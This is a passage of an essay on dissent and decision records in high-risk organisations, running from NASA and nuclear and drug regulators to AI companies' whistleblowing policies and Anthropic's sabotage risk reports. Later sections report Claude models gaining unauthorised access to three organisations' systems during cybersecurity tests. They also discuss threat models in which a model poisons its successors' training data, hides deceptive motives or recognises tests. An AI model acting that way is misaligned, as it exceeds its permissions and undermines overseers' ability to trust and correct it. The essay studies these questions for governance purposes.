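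Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both procedures. Peck argued that new research on nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence, and that it should shut down until its owner could show otherwise. After an unsuccessful non-concurrence in 2012, Peck filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013. The panel disagreed with Peck about which earthquake standard applied. The executive director rejected the final appeal in September 2014, and the plant kept running throughout the process.

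Peck got a panel, written reasons and an appeal, which is more than most company employees would get. But the procedure was too slow to affect what the plant did in the meantime. Staff also rarely use it. By the NRC's numbering, Peck's opinion was only the second of 2013, at an agency with nearly 4,000 employees. Staff may settle most disagreements earlier, or they may not think filing is worth the trouble.

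Some evidence supports the less flattering explanation. In 2016 seven NRC engineers used a petition procedure meant for the public to raise a flaw in the electrical design of nearly all American nuclear plants, which suggests that they doubted the internal procedures would get results. A 2018 internal NRC study of reprisals collected complaints from staff who believed managers had marked them down or excluded them from assignments for using the dissent procedures. People who have lost an argument may mistake a poor appraisal for revenge, but their colleagues will hear about the complaint whether or not it is justified.

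### The Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires each of its centres, such as the one for drugs, to have a procedure for scientific disputes among its staff. A reviewer first takes the disagreement up through the centre's managers, and can then appeal to a board led by the agency's chief scientist. The board mainly checks whether the centre followed its procedure and gave the reviewer a fair hearing. The commissioner, who heads the agency, makes the final decision.

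The best-known case concerned eteplirsen, a drug made by Sarepta for boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which the body makes almost none of a protein that muscles need. The main trial had only 12 patients. After about three and a half years of treatment, they had on average 0.93% of the normal amount of the protein. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, decided that this amount was reasonably likely to help patients and that the agency should approve the drug. Ellis Unger, a senior official who had overseen the review, thought the evidence was far too weak and appealed her decision in July.

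Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, led the board and also doubted the evidence. In September the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock's judgement, and the FDA approved the drug three days later. Unger lost his appeal, but it took only two months, and the FDA waited for the decision before approving the drug. The agency also published everyone's arguments, so doctors and insurers could read why its own experts disagreed.

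The FDA has also treated dissenters badly. In 2009 a group of its scientists complained to Barack Obama's transition team that managers had pressed them to approve unsafe medical devices. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the agency had secretly monitored the computers of several of these scientists and captured their messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. The FDA said it had suspected them of leaking companies' confidential information. That was a legitimate worry, but a leak investigation can easily expand to cover everything a critic has written.

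Under the FDA's *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017), a drug company that disagrees with a refusal can appeal to successively higher managers, each of whom aims to answer within 30 days. The appeal has to rely on evidence the original reviewers had, and any new data goes back to them first. An AI company could give its product team the same right. A product lead who thinks a bad test has blocked a harmless model deserves a written answer from someone senior, and would then have less reason to lobby the chief executive in private.

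| Procedure | When staff can use it | Who answers | Time limit | Last appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA dissenting opinion | Before or after a decision | The next level of management | None in days | Head of NASA |
| NRC non-concurrence | Before a manager signs a document | The managers responsible for the document | Before signature | None, but the employee can file a differing professional opinion |
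| NRC differing professional opinion | After the agency has taken a position | Head of the office, advised by a panel | Goal of 120 days | Usually the executive director for operations |
| FDA scientific dispute | During a review or after a manager has decided | Managers in the centre | Set by each centre | Commissioner, advised by a board |

### A hard case: bringing back Starliner's crew

In June 2024 two NASA astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, flew to the International Space Station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. They expected to stay about eight days. Five of the capsule's small manoeuvring thrusters failed as it approached the station, and engineers disagreed about whether it could bring the astronauts home safely. Boeing believed it could, but some NASA staff thought nobody understood the thrusters well enough to predict what they would do.

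The disagreement went up from the programme that managed Starliner to an agency-wide review that included the technical authorities. On 24 August NASA announced that the capsule would return without its crew. Its leaders said that every NASA organisation in the review had favoured this. Bill Nelson, then head of NASA, said that past accidents, in which people's warnings had not come forward, had affected the decision. Starliner landed safely in September, though another thruster failed on the way down. The astronauts came home the following March in a SpaceX capsule.

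The safe landing doesn't prove that the cautious side was wrong. If the chance of losing the crew had been one in 50, the capsule would still have landed safely 49 times in 50. NASA had to judge the decision by what it knew in August, and by that test the decision was a good one.

NASA's investigation of the flight, published in February 2026, describes a much worse process. Disagreements about how to bring the crew home led to unprofessional behaviour while the astronauts were still in orbit. Staff recalled shouting in meetings, and some felt that managers dismissed people who did not support the outcome they wanted. NASA wanted two companies to be able to carry astronauts, and this influenced technical decisions. Jared Isaacman, by then the agency's head, said that the failures of leadership and decision-making troubled him more than the hardware faults.

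The objections reached people who could act on them, but the staff who raised them suffered for it in ways that no rule on appeals could prevent. Circumstances also helped the cautious side, because the capsule was docked safely at the station, which gave NASA 11 weeks to argue, and SpaceX could provide another way home. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-6.1 Astra, since it had other models to sell. A dissent procedure faces a harder test when there is no substitute and the decision is due within days.

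The other agencies' procedures would have worked less well for Starliner. A differing professional opinion at the NRC could have taken until October even if the agency had met its time goal. Non-concurrence would have been fast enough because it happens before anyone signs, which is also why it is probably the best procedure to copy for a release decision.

### What AI companies offer their staff

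In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter known as Right to Warn. It followed the discovery that OpenAI's exit agreements could make departing staff forfeit shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and promised to change the agreements. According to TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting 'Right to Warn'*, the signatories demanded that companies stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with the company, regulators or independent organisations, support open criticism, and not retaliate. All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

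Companies have since met some of these demands. Anthropic lets staff report a possible breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. They can send the report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record what it finds and protect the person who made the report. It also promises not to use agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

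Every quarter, the company tells its board about these reports, including the ones it could not substantiate, so whoever rejects a report can't keep the board from hearing about it. But the policy sets no deadline in days and doesn't guarantee the author an answer.

OpenAI has had a 24-hour anonymous Integrity Line since April 2024. The company's Raising Concerns Policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may go to government agencies, including the office of California's attorney general. The policy deals with AI safety concerns separately from misconduct, so an employee can report a danger without accusing a colleague. OpenAI also tells staff it prefers that they raise concerns through ordinary discussion where possible.

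OpenAI published this policy in October 2024, before any other major AI company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised that version for running its channels through the legal department, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. It added that OpenAI could dismiss most staff at will and that those dismissed might lose large future payouts. OpenAI later expanded the policy, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, had sent OpenAI detailed criticisms of the earlier version, so it was partly judging how far the company had followed its advice.

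In the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI linked to its public policy, while at least two other companies replied that they had policies but that these were not public. Employees who have to log in to a company system to read such a policy may reasonably worry that the company can see them looking it up.

### Reporting a breach and disputing a judgement

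Most of these channels work best for an employee who believes somebody broke a rule, but often everyone in a release dispute has followed the rules. In the invented example, the executive might read both estimates, decide that product's 0.3 successful attacks a year is more likely than research's 1.2, write down the reasons and approve the release. A researcher who thinks this is a serious mistake has no breach to report. If the researcher reports one anyway, an investigator will correctly find that the executive followed the policy, and the company will close the case without reconsidering the estimate.

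At Anthropic, the internal comments on a risk report come closest to filling this gap, because they eventually reach people above those who made the decision. But nobody has to answer them, and a dispute over one launch may need to be settled before the next report. OpenAI's category of AI safety concerns is broad enough to include a disputed judgement, though a channel that suits a frightened employee may work poorly for arguing about a filter's pass rate.

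A company could fill the gap with a short procedure modelled on non-concurrence. The objector writes a page that names the disputed judgement and the evidence against it. The executive must reply in writing within two working days and address that judgement. An objector who is still not satisfied has one day to appeal to a board member named in advance, who has five working days to decide. The company holds the launch until the dispute is settled. The procedure takes at most eight working days, which fits within the two-week pause suggested earlier for disputed releases.

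Executives may fear that staff will use appeals to block everything. If each month of delay costs $20 million, an appeal lasting eight working days costs about $7 million, and three a year would cost about $21 million. The company could limit abuse by requiring a second colleague to sign each appeal and allowing only one appeal on each point. It should not punish staff for losing an appeal, because they would soon raise only objections that were already obvious.

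The board member may know much less about the model than either side. One remedy, modeled on the NRC's panel, is to let the board member consult two specialists who did not work on the release, one of them chosen by the objector. In a small field, two such specialists may be hard to find at short notice.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to examine it.

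Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account. OpenAI was looking for the source who had leaked information about its models' design to a news site. Its security staff questioned the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in their chats on Signal, a private messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who was helping METR. A week later, OpenAI called the three into meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

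OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints in full, the company said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. It said that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

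The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak said that OpenAI explained the dismissal only verbally, citing the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for the industry on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and said that the company had authorised the conversation and that the document contained no secrets. In a post quoted by Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni wrote that the company had dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

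OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, which was access to an executive's email. Wang replied that the company had granted this access for recruiting and had not removed it when asked, and that opening a sensitive message had been a mistake, which Wang reported immediately. The spokeswoman said that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company did object to.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without harming the three or exposing its secrets. It had also tolerated a good deal of public criticism from them. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post by Korbak, who was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. But Korbak had also argued inside the company that METR needed more access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety,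 wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property away from outside groups. Dismissing someone who recently disagreed with an executive in this way will look like retaliation even if it isn't.

OpenAI says that its policies were clear. In their letter to board members and the company's safety committees, the researchers say that staff were working out policy as they went along, because nobody had investigated an incident like this before. If OpenAI had a dated rule on which messages and apps staff could use with outside evaluators, it could settle the question by showing that rule to its employees, without revealing anything about the three.

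The letter urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that they don't have to guess. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the letter's argument that having such procedures is "itself an essential safety mechanism". When Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's in October, it told its own staff to share information with them except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. Some researchers will disagree with those limits, but they at least know what they may share.

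OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators. thezvi replies that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it, so employees will need to see it make a sacrifice or do something else convincing. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. A justified dismissal could frighten them as much as an unjustified one if they never learn the reason.

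A company can reduce this harm without publishing private details. It could require a board member outside the employee's chain of command to review the dismissal of anyone who formally dissented in the past year. The reviewer would read the evidence, hear the employee and tell staff only whether the dismissal would have happened without the dissent. The company could still cut off the employee's access to its systems immediately if it feared a leak. The review would make it slightly harder to dismiss an employee who performs poorly and files an objection for protection, but it still seems worthwhile.

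### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced models. They may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in certain ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

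Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company has to update the person who made a report every month on its investigation, and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

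A good-faith disagreement about risk can therefore qualify, but only if it concerns a very large danger. The employee doesn't have to allege a breach or turn out to be right. A biologist who reasonably believes that a model's filters would let a terrorist make a pathogen is probably protected. In the invented example, if each successful attack did $5 million of damage, a researcher who thought the company had underestimated the number of successful attacks would be far below the threshold. The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off wouldn't qualify either. A product manager who notices a catastrophic danger may also fall outside these rules, because assessing such risks is not part of the job. However, California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of law.

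The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their report is true, and can report to the company or directly to a public authority. A company must normally acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the company then dismisses the whistleblower and the case goes to court, the company must prove that it had good reasons unrelated to the report.

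A difference of opinion about how much risk to accept does not in itself break the law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee could argue that a careless assessment does. How good an assessment has to be is a matter of judgement, and the employee could not be sure that a court would agree. The EU's Code of Practice goes a little further, saying that companies should not retaliate against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks, provided the staff have reasonable grounds to believe the information. Staff do not have to allege a breach.

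Protection under the California and EU rules also depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, and the EU directive mainly covers reports to the employer and public authorities, protecting public disclosure only in limited circumstances. Because the law may not protect them, staff whose job includes talking to evaluators need written permission from their company. No whistleblower law makes a company reconsider a release, so even if a dismissed researcher receives compensation years later, the model will have been on sale all that time.

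### Robinson's case for culture over rules

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned after these dismissals and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. In a passage that Business Today quotes, Robinson wrote that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws".

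Robinson argues that OpenAI is full of people who have succeeded through extreme confidence and assume they can solve problems as they come up. The company releases a system, sees what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. Robinson thinks this is too dangerous for systems that may become smarter than people, and that the company does not take enough care as it hurries from one launch to the next. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that Robinson wants AI companies to rely more on the safety expertise of other fields, and thinks they need new science to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching.

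OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, did not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage, and paused training or held models back when necessary. By then it had both paused training and held models back, so its culture evidently didn't rule out caution. Robinson's essay is also one person's view, although Robinson was well placed to judge.

The Starliner case gives Robinson some support. NASA had the dissent procedure and the separate technical authority, yet its staff still shouted at each other and felt that managers ignored them. But without the rules, the people who doubted the thrusters might have had no review above the Starliner programme where they could win the argument. Robinson's comparison with nuclear power and aviation also supports having rules, because much of those industries' expertise consists of checklists, reporting duties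 and limits on who may overrule whom, and their careful habits came partly from decades of following such rules.

Leaders can adopt a dissent procedure in a week, but changing what staff believe about the company takes years and depends mostly on what happens to people who use the procedure. New employees will ask what happened to the last person who objected to a launch and lost. If that person still works there, with a good project and a normal promotion, new employees will find that more convincing than the policy.

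## Recording the disagreement and checking the decision later

Months after a release, somebody may ask whether the company was right to go ahead, and by then people will remember the dispute badly. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth showed this in 1975 with students who had estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A researcher whose warning came true may remember it as firmer than it was, and a product manager whose launch went well will remember being sure. A company can avoid much of this by writing a short record on the day of the decision and leaving it unchanged.

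### What goes into the record

The record starts with the question in one sentence, because a dispute about a filter can drift into a dispute about whether the company is careful enough. It then lists the evidence available on that date, so that nobody later blames the decider for ignoring a test that had not yet finished. Each side enters its estimate and reasons in its own words, and the two sides state the crux together. The record then lists the options they considered, with rough costs. Finally, the decider writes and signs the decision, answers each objection, sets any conditions and names the events that would reopen the matter.

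People tend to describe the events that would reopen a decision too vaguely. "If the risk increases" is useless because nobody will notice when it happens. A good entry contains a number or an observable event, and the name of the person who watches for it.

Someone from neither team should compile the record, which takes an hour or two if both sides have already written down their estimates. A company that required a full record for every small update would soon get careless ones, so it should probably require them only for disputed releases and those it could not reverse.

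Corrections belong in a dated list at the front of the document, with the original wording kept, so that readers who relied on an earlier version can see what to reconsider. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has such a list. Three days after publishing the document, the company clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

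### A specimen

This record continues the invented example of the cyber filter.

| Entry | Model K, 3 March |
|---|---|
| Question | May we sell Model K to everyone with the present cyber filter? The limit is 0.5 successful attacks a year |
| Evidence on this date | Joint test, 28 February: 9 of 300 attacks passed the filter. Nobody has tested the identity checks |
| Product's estimate | 0.3 a year: 200 attempts, 5% success after the filter, as with our last model |
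| Research's estimate | 1.2 a year: 400 attempts, 10% success, because a more capable model will attract more skilled criminals |
| Crux | Number and skill of attackers, which we cannot measure before launch |
| Options | Full release; six weeks' delay for a better filter ($30 million); identity-checked customers only ($8 million) |
| Decision | Identity-checked customers only. Signed by the chief executive |
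| Objection and answer | Research: criminals will use false identities. Answer: a tester will try to open 50 false accounts, and we will not launch if more than 20 succeed |
| Conditions | Filter pass rate of 1.25% or less before wider release. Approval ends on 3 September |
| Reopens if | We count more than 41 misuse attempts in a quarter, or anyone publishes a general bypass. The head of monitoring checks weekly |
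| Forecasts to score | Misuse attempts by 3 June: product 20, research 40 |

The limit of 20 false accounts in 50 assumes that identity checks stop 60% of attempts. The test is rough, because even if half of all false accounts get through, about one test in ten would still show 20 or fewer. The figure of 41 is a quarter of the 166 attempts a year that the research team's other numbers allow. Anyone reading the record in June can redo this arithmetic with the real count.

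### Anthropic's pilot report: right conclusion, weaker argument

Companies rarely publish disagreements of this kind. The fullest example is a sabotage report that Anthropic released in October 2025, along with two reviews of the report, as practice for duties the company expected to have later. The company defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways such harm could begin, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible", but the staff involved could not agree on a numerical estimate.

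Much of the conclusion about Opus 4 rested on three claims: that the model was unreliable at long and complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which had the same information, checked the facts and wrote a critique. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, recalls that this team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

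In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the outside reviewer METR also accepted the report's main conclusion and sorted its own objections by severity. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant one created real uncertainty about a claim but did not overturn the conclusion, and a critical one would probably have overturned it. METR found nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones.

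METR's most important objection was that a model might hide a deceptive motive without planning to. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was very unlikely to hide one, because it would have to plan to do so without writing its reasoning down. METR replied that a model could learn in training to leave such thoughts out, much as a person acts by instinct. A model might also recognise tests this way, in which case good behaviour during tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. METR's third significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some acts of sabotage, including poisoning training data.

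METR still thought the risk was low, largely because Opus 4's abilities were limited and earlier models had caused no such trouble. That reasoning applies only to Opus 4 and similar models. The same three gaps could become critical in a much more capable successor, so a decision-maker who records only that the reviewers agreed loses the most useful part of the review. METR asked Anthropic to specify which evidence the conclusion depended on. A decision record should do the same, because that evidence should be checked again before the next release.

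METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had done only one interview by the time it published. Anthropic checked METR's text for confidential information before publication and changed nothing.

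Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they did not endorse every concern in the two reviews. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they preferred to publish. Their announcement does not identify the concerns they rejected, so it does not answer each objection, as a decision record should.

The exercise was also slow. It took about six months and, by Bowman's account, conversations with hundreds of people. The report appeared five months after Opus 4 went on sale, so it could not have informed that launch. The exercise did uncover a fault in file permissions that nobody had been tracking, even though the case against two or three of the nine dangers turned out to depend on those permissions.

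### The reports of early 2026

Anthropic repeated the exercise in February 2026 with its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) had good access this time, receiving five passages that the public version omits, a draft of the internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It reached a similar verdict to the earlier one, agreeing that the risk was very low but finding several of the supporting claims weak.

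Later that month Anthropic published its first general risk report under the new policy. The *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risks from sabotage and from known biological and chemical weapons very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from automated research very low, and the risk from new kinds of weapons low, with substantial uncertainty.

METR was harsher about the section on automated research, which relied on the staff survey with the one-sided follow-up. METR believed the section's conclusion on other grounds but did not think the report adequately supported it. At a release meeting, a conclusion that is probably right but inadequately supported should count as a pass for the present model only. The team that wrote the argument should have to produce a better one before anyone relies on the conclusion again.

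In both cases METR published two reviews, one of the original report and one of a revised version. For the section on automated research, METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original review. This is good advice, because a reader who sees only the final text will conclude that the reviewers found little to correct. In the 2025 pilot, an earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, about twice as many as the published version.

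### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

Anthropic's next risk report, dated 14 August, described a serious process failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological and chemical weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this access and that many of the vendors who vetted them had weak screening. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging.

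Anthropic then had a model search the contractors' side of all the conversations. Staff read the flagged conversations, leaving out those from the company's own teams and testers' deliberate attacks, and also read a sample of the attacks. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but it now considered other faults of the same kind more likely.

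The February report had not considered the contractor platforms. In August Anthropic changed its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. Companies should correct records this way, because readers can compare the two ratings and see why they differ. The episode also exposes a weakness in reopening rules, since with logging switched off, no count of misuse attempts could have reached any threshold. Whoever watches for a reopening event should regularly send a harmless test signal through the system to check that the counter works.

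The same report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Outsiders learned about the disagreement among staff from a review by the company's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had given the model access to internal messages and documents and asked it to check the draft for omissions. The review, which took 24 minutes, stated that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

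The Next Web's account contains neither side's estimate nor its reasons, so outsiders know there was a dispute but not what its crux was. Readers would have learned much more from a paragraph by each side. The model's review also criticised one section as too reassuring and objected that Anthropic had cut an informative incident entirely instead of describing it in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published without fully addressing them, saying it would have done more with more time. An automated reader can catch omissions quickly and with little effort. But a Claude model has an obvious conflict of interest when it judges a report on Claude models, as the review itself pointed out, and people still have to decide whether an omission matters.

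thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had doubted the value of these reports and changed his mind, because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. He assumes that the company is not leaving out the worst, which readers have no way to check for themselves. Outside reviewers with the full text can check some of it.

### The rule that reviewers state their disagreements

Anthropic's policy requires external reviewers to assess whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, and to recommend ways to reduce the risk. They must also state whether they disagree with any key claim, and why, and whether any passage missing from the public version is material to those disagreements. Without this last requirement, a company could remove the passage its reviewers dispute, and the public would see only a vague complaint.

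A required section for disagreements makes it harder for a reviewer to stay politely silent. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, and reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review.

A full review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and also omits information that an outside researcher would need. In other cases, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can request one, but it had not done so by August 2026, according to The Next Web. Reviewers receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

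The policy does not include the same question for employees, whose criticisms go to the board and the LTBT in whatever form they choose. A company could easily give its internal reviewers the same heading to fill in, and accept "none" as an answer. The board could then distinguish reviewers who had considered the matter and agreed from those who had only corrected the statistics.

### Candour and the risk of lawsuits

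Records can hurt the company that keeps them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own old tests. It then disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. US Representative Greg Casar demanded more information. In a follow-up letter, his office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident.

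Written objections may hurt the company in court. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a warning that an executive read and overruled may persuade a jury that the company knew of the danger. New Mexico based part of its case over Meta's chatbots on employees' messages. Staff who expect a hostile lawyer to read their words may write nothing, or may change "the filter fails on long conversations" to "there is room to improve coverage".

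Discouraging written records does not get rid of the evidence, because worried employees will still complain in emails and chats, and can testify about what they said aloud. A message that reads "we all know this isn't safe" looks worse in court without a record of the tests, the answer and the added safeguard that followed it. Deleting messages once a lawsuit is foreseeable can also bring penalties. A complete record is usually the best defence for a company that dealt with an objection sensibly.

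The most damaging document is an unanswered objection, so a prompt written answer protects both the company and the person who objected. It also helps if people write about evidence and leave out motives. "Nine of 300 attacks got through" will cause less trouble than "management only cares about the launch" and is more useful to the decider.

If only the people involved, the board and the auditors can open the record, frank remarks are less likely to leak and details of how to beat a filter are less likely to reach an attacker. Limiting access does not keep a document from a court. Copying a lawyer into every message doesn't either, because legal privilege covers confidential requests for legal advice, not ordinary engineering judgements. Sending all disputes through the legal department would slow them down and might give the company no protection.

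American hospitals have stronger legal protection. Since 2005, federal law has kept certain analyses of medical errors out of most lawsuits when hospitals prepare them for recognised patient safety organisations, though patients can still obtain the original medical records. AI developers have no comparable protection. A similar law might make their staff more candid, but it would also make it harder for injured people to prove that a company ignored a warning. Legislators who wanted to try it could protect the later analysis of a mistake and leave the test results, objections and decision available to courts.

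Some exposure will remain whatever the company does. A firm that regularly overrules good warnings will accumulate records of doing so, and the public has little reason to shield it from the consequences.

### Scoring the forecasts

Teams can't tell from one quiet year whether an estimate of a rare catastrophe was accurate, because a quiet year is likely whether the chance was one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. They can instead record forecasts of more common events, such as the number of misuse attempts in a quarter or whether a bypass will appear within 90 days.

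For a yes-or-no event, the usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the product team gives a 10% chance of a bypass and the research team gives 40%. If a bypass appears, the product team scores 0.81 and the research team 0.36. If none appears, they score 0.01 and 0.16.

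A single result is weak evidence of which team forecasts better. If the true chance of a bypass was 40%, there would still be no bypass 60% of the time, and product would then score better despite its worse forecast. Over 20 similar, independent forecasts, product would have the better overall score only about 5% of the time. A company should therefore pool results across several models before concluding that one team consistently overestimates or underestimates risk.

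Pooling cannot remove two distortions. First, if the company withholds a model, there is no misuse to count, so most forecasts about refused releases go unscored, and excessive caution is harder to detect than excessive confidence. Second, a warning may lead the company to add a safeguard that prevents the harm, which makes the person who gave the warning look wrong. To avoid this, forecasters should state which safeguards they are assuming. It is best not to tie bonuses to scores, because people would then pick easy questions.

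### Claude Opus 4.6: a case for reopening

Staff noticed the faults of the withdrawn GPT-4o update within days because everybody was watching the launch. Older models get less attention. In August 2026, two outlets reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which was no longer Anthropic's newest model, readily produced sexually explicit text that the company's rules forbid. Scott wrote in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that the model complied with all ten direct requests. A researcher had reported the gap through Anthropic's bug bounty and received only automated replies. Begeek also wrote, in *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026), that the report seemed to have received no real answer.

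The evidence supports the central claim that the model stayed in service. Dubach (2026) noted on 7 November that customers could still use Opus 4.6 and that Anthropic listed 5 February 2027 as its earliest retirement date. The other claims are less certain, because both articles are secondary accounts and may depend on the same researcher. Scott describes a decision to keep a flawed model running, but gives no evidence that anyone at Anthropic considered the question. It is also unclear from the articles whether the company repaired the safeguard between August and November. The failure concerned explicit material, so it does not show that the filters against weapons were weak.

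Ten requests is a small sample, but it is enough here because a model that complied with fewer than 74% of such requests would comply with all ten less than 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.049).

With a reopening rule, a named employee would have repeated the ten requests within a day or two and, if they succeeded, sent the matter back to whoever approved the model. That person could have added a newer filter, limited the model to customers who check their users' ages, withdrawn it, or left it unchanged and written down why. Leaving it unchanged might be defensible, because Opus 4.6 handled about 1.17 million requests on one August day, by Scott's figure, and a sudden withdrawal would have broken many customers' products. But teenagers can reach a model through another company's app, so somebody should have had to weigh the risk to them against the disruption to customers.

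The record also has to list everywhere a model runs. Begeek reported that two of the three older Claude models it named were also available through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. A safeguard that Anthropic added only to its own app would not have covered customers using those services.

An accident at another company is also a good reason to reopen a decision, as Anthropic's search of its old tests illustrates. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also says that Anthropic planned an independent review of the incidents with METR.

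### Auditing a sample of decisions

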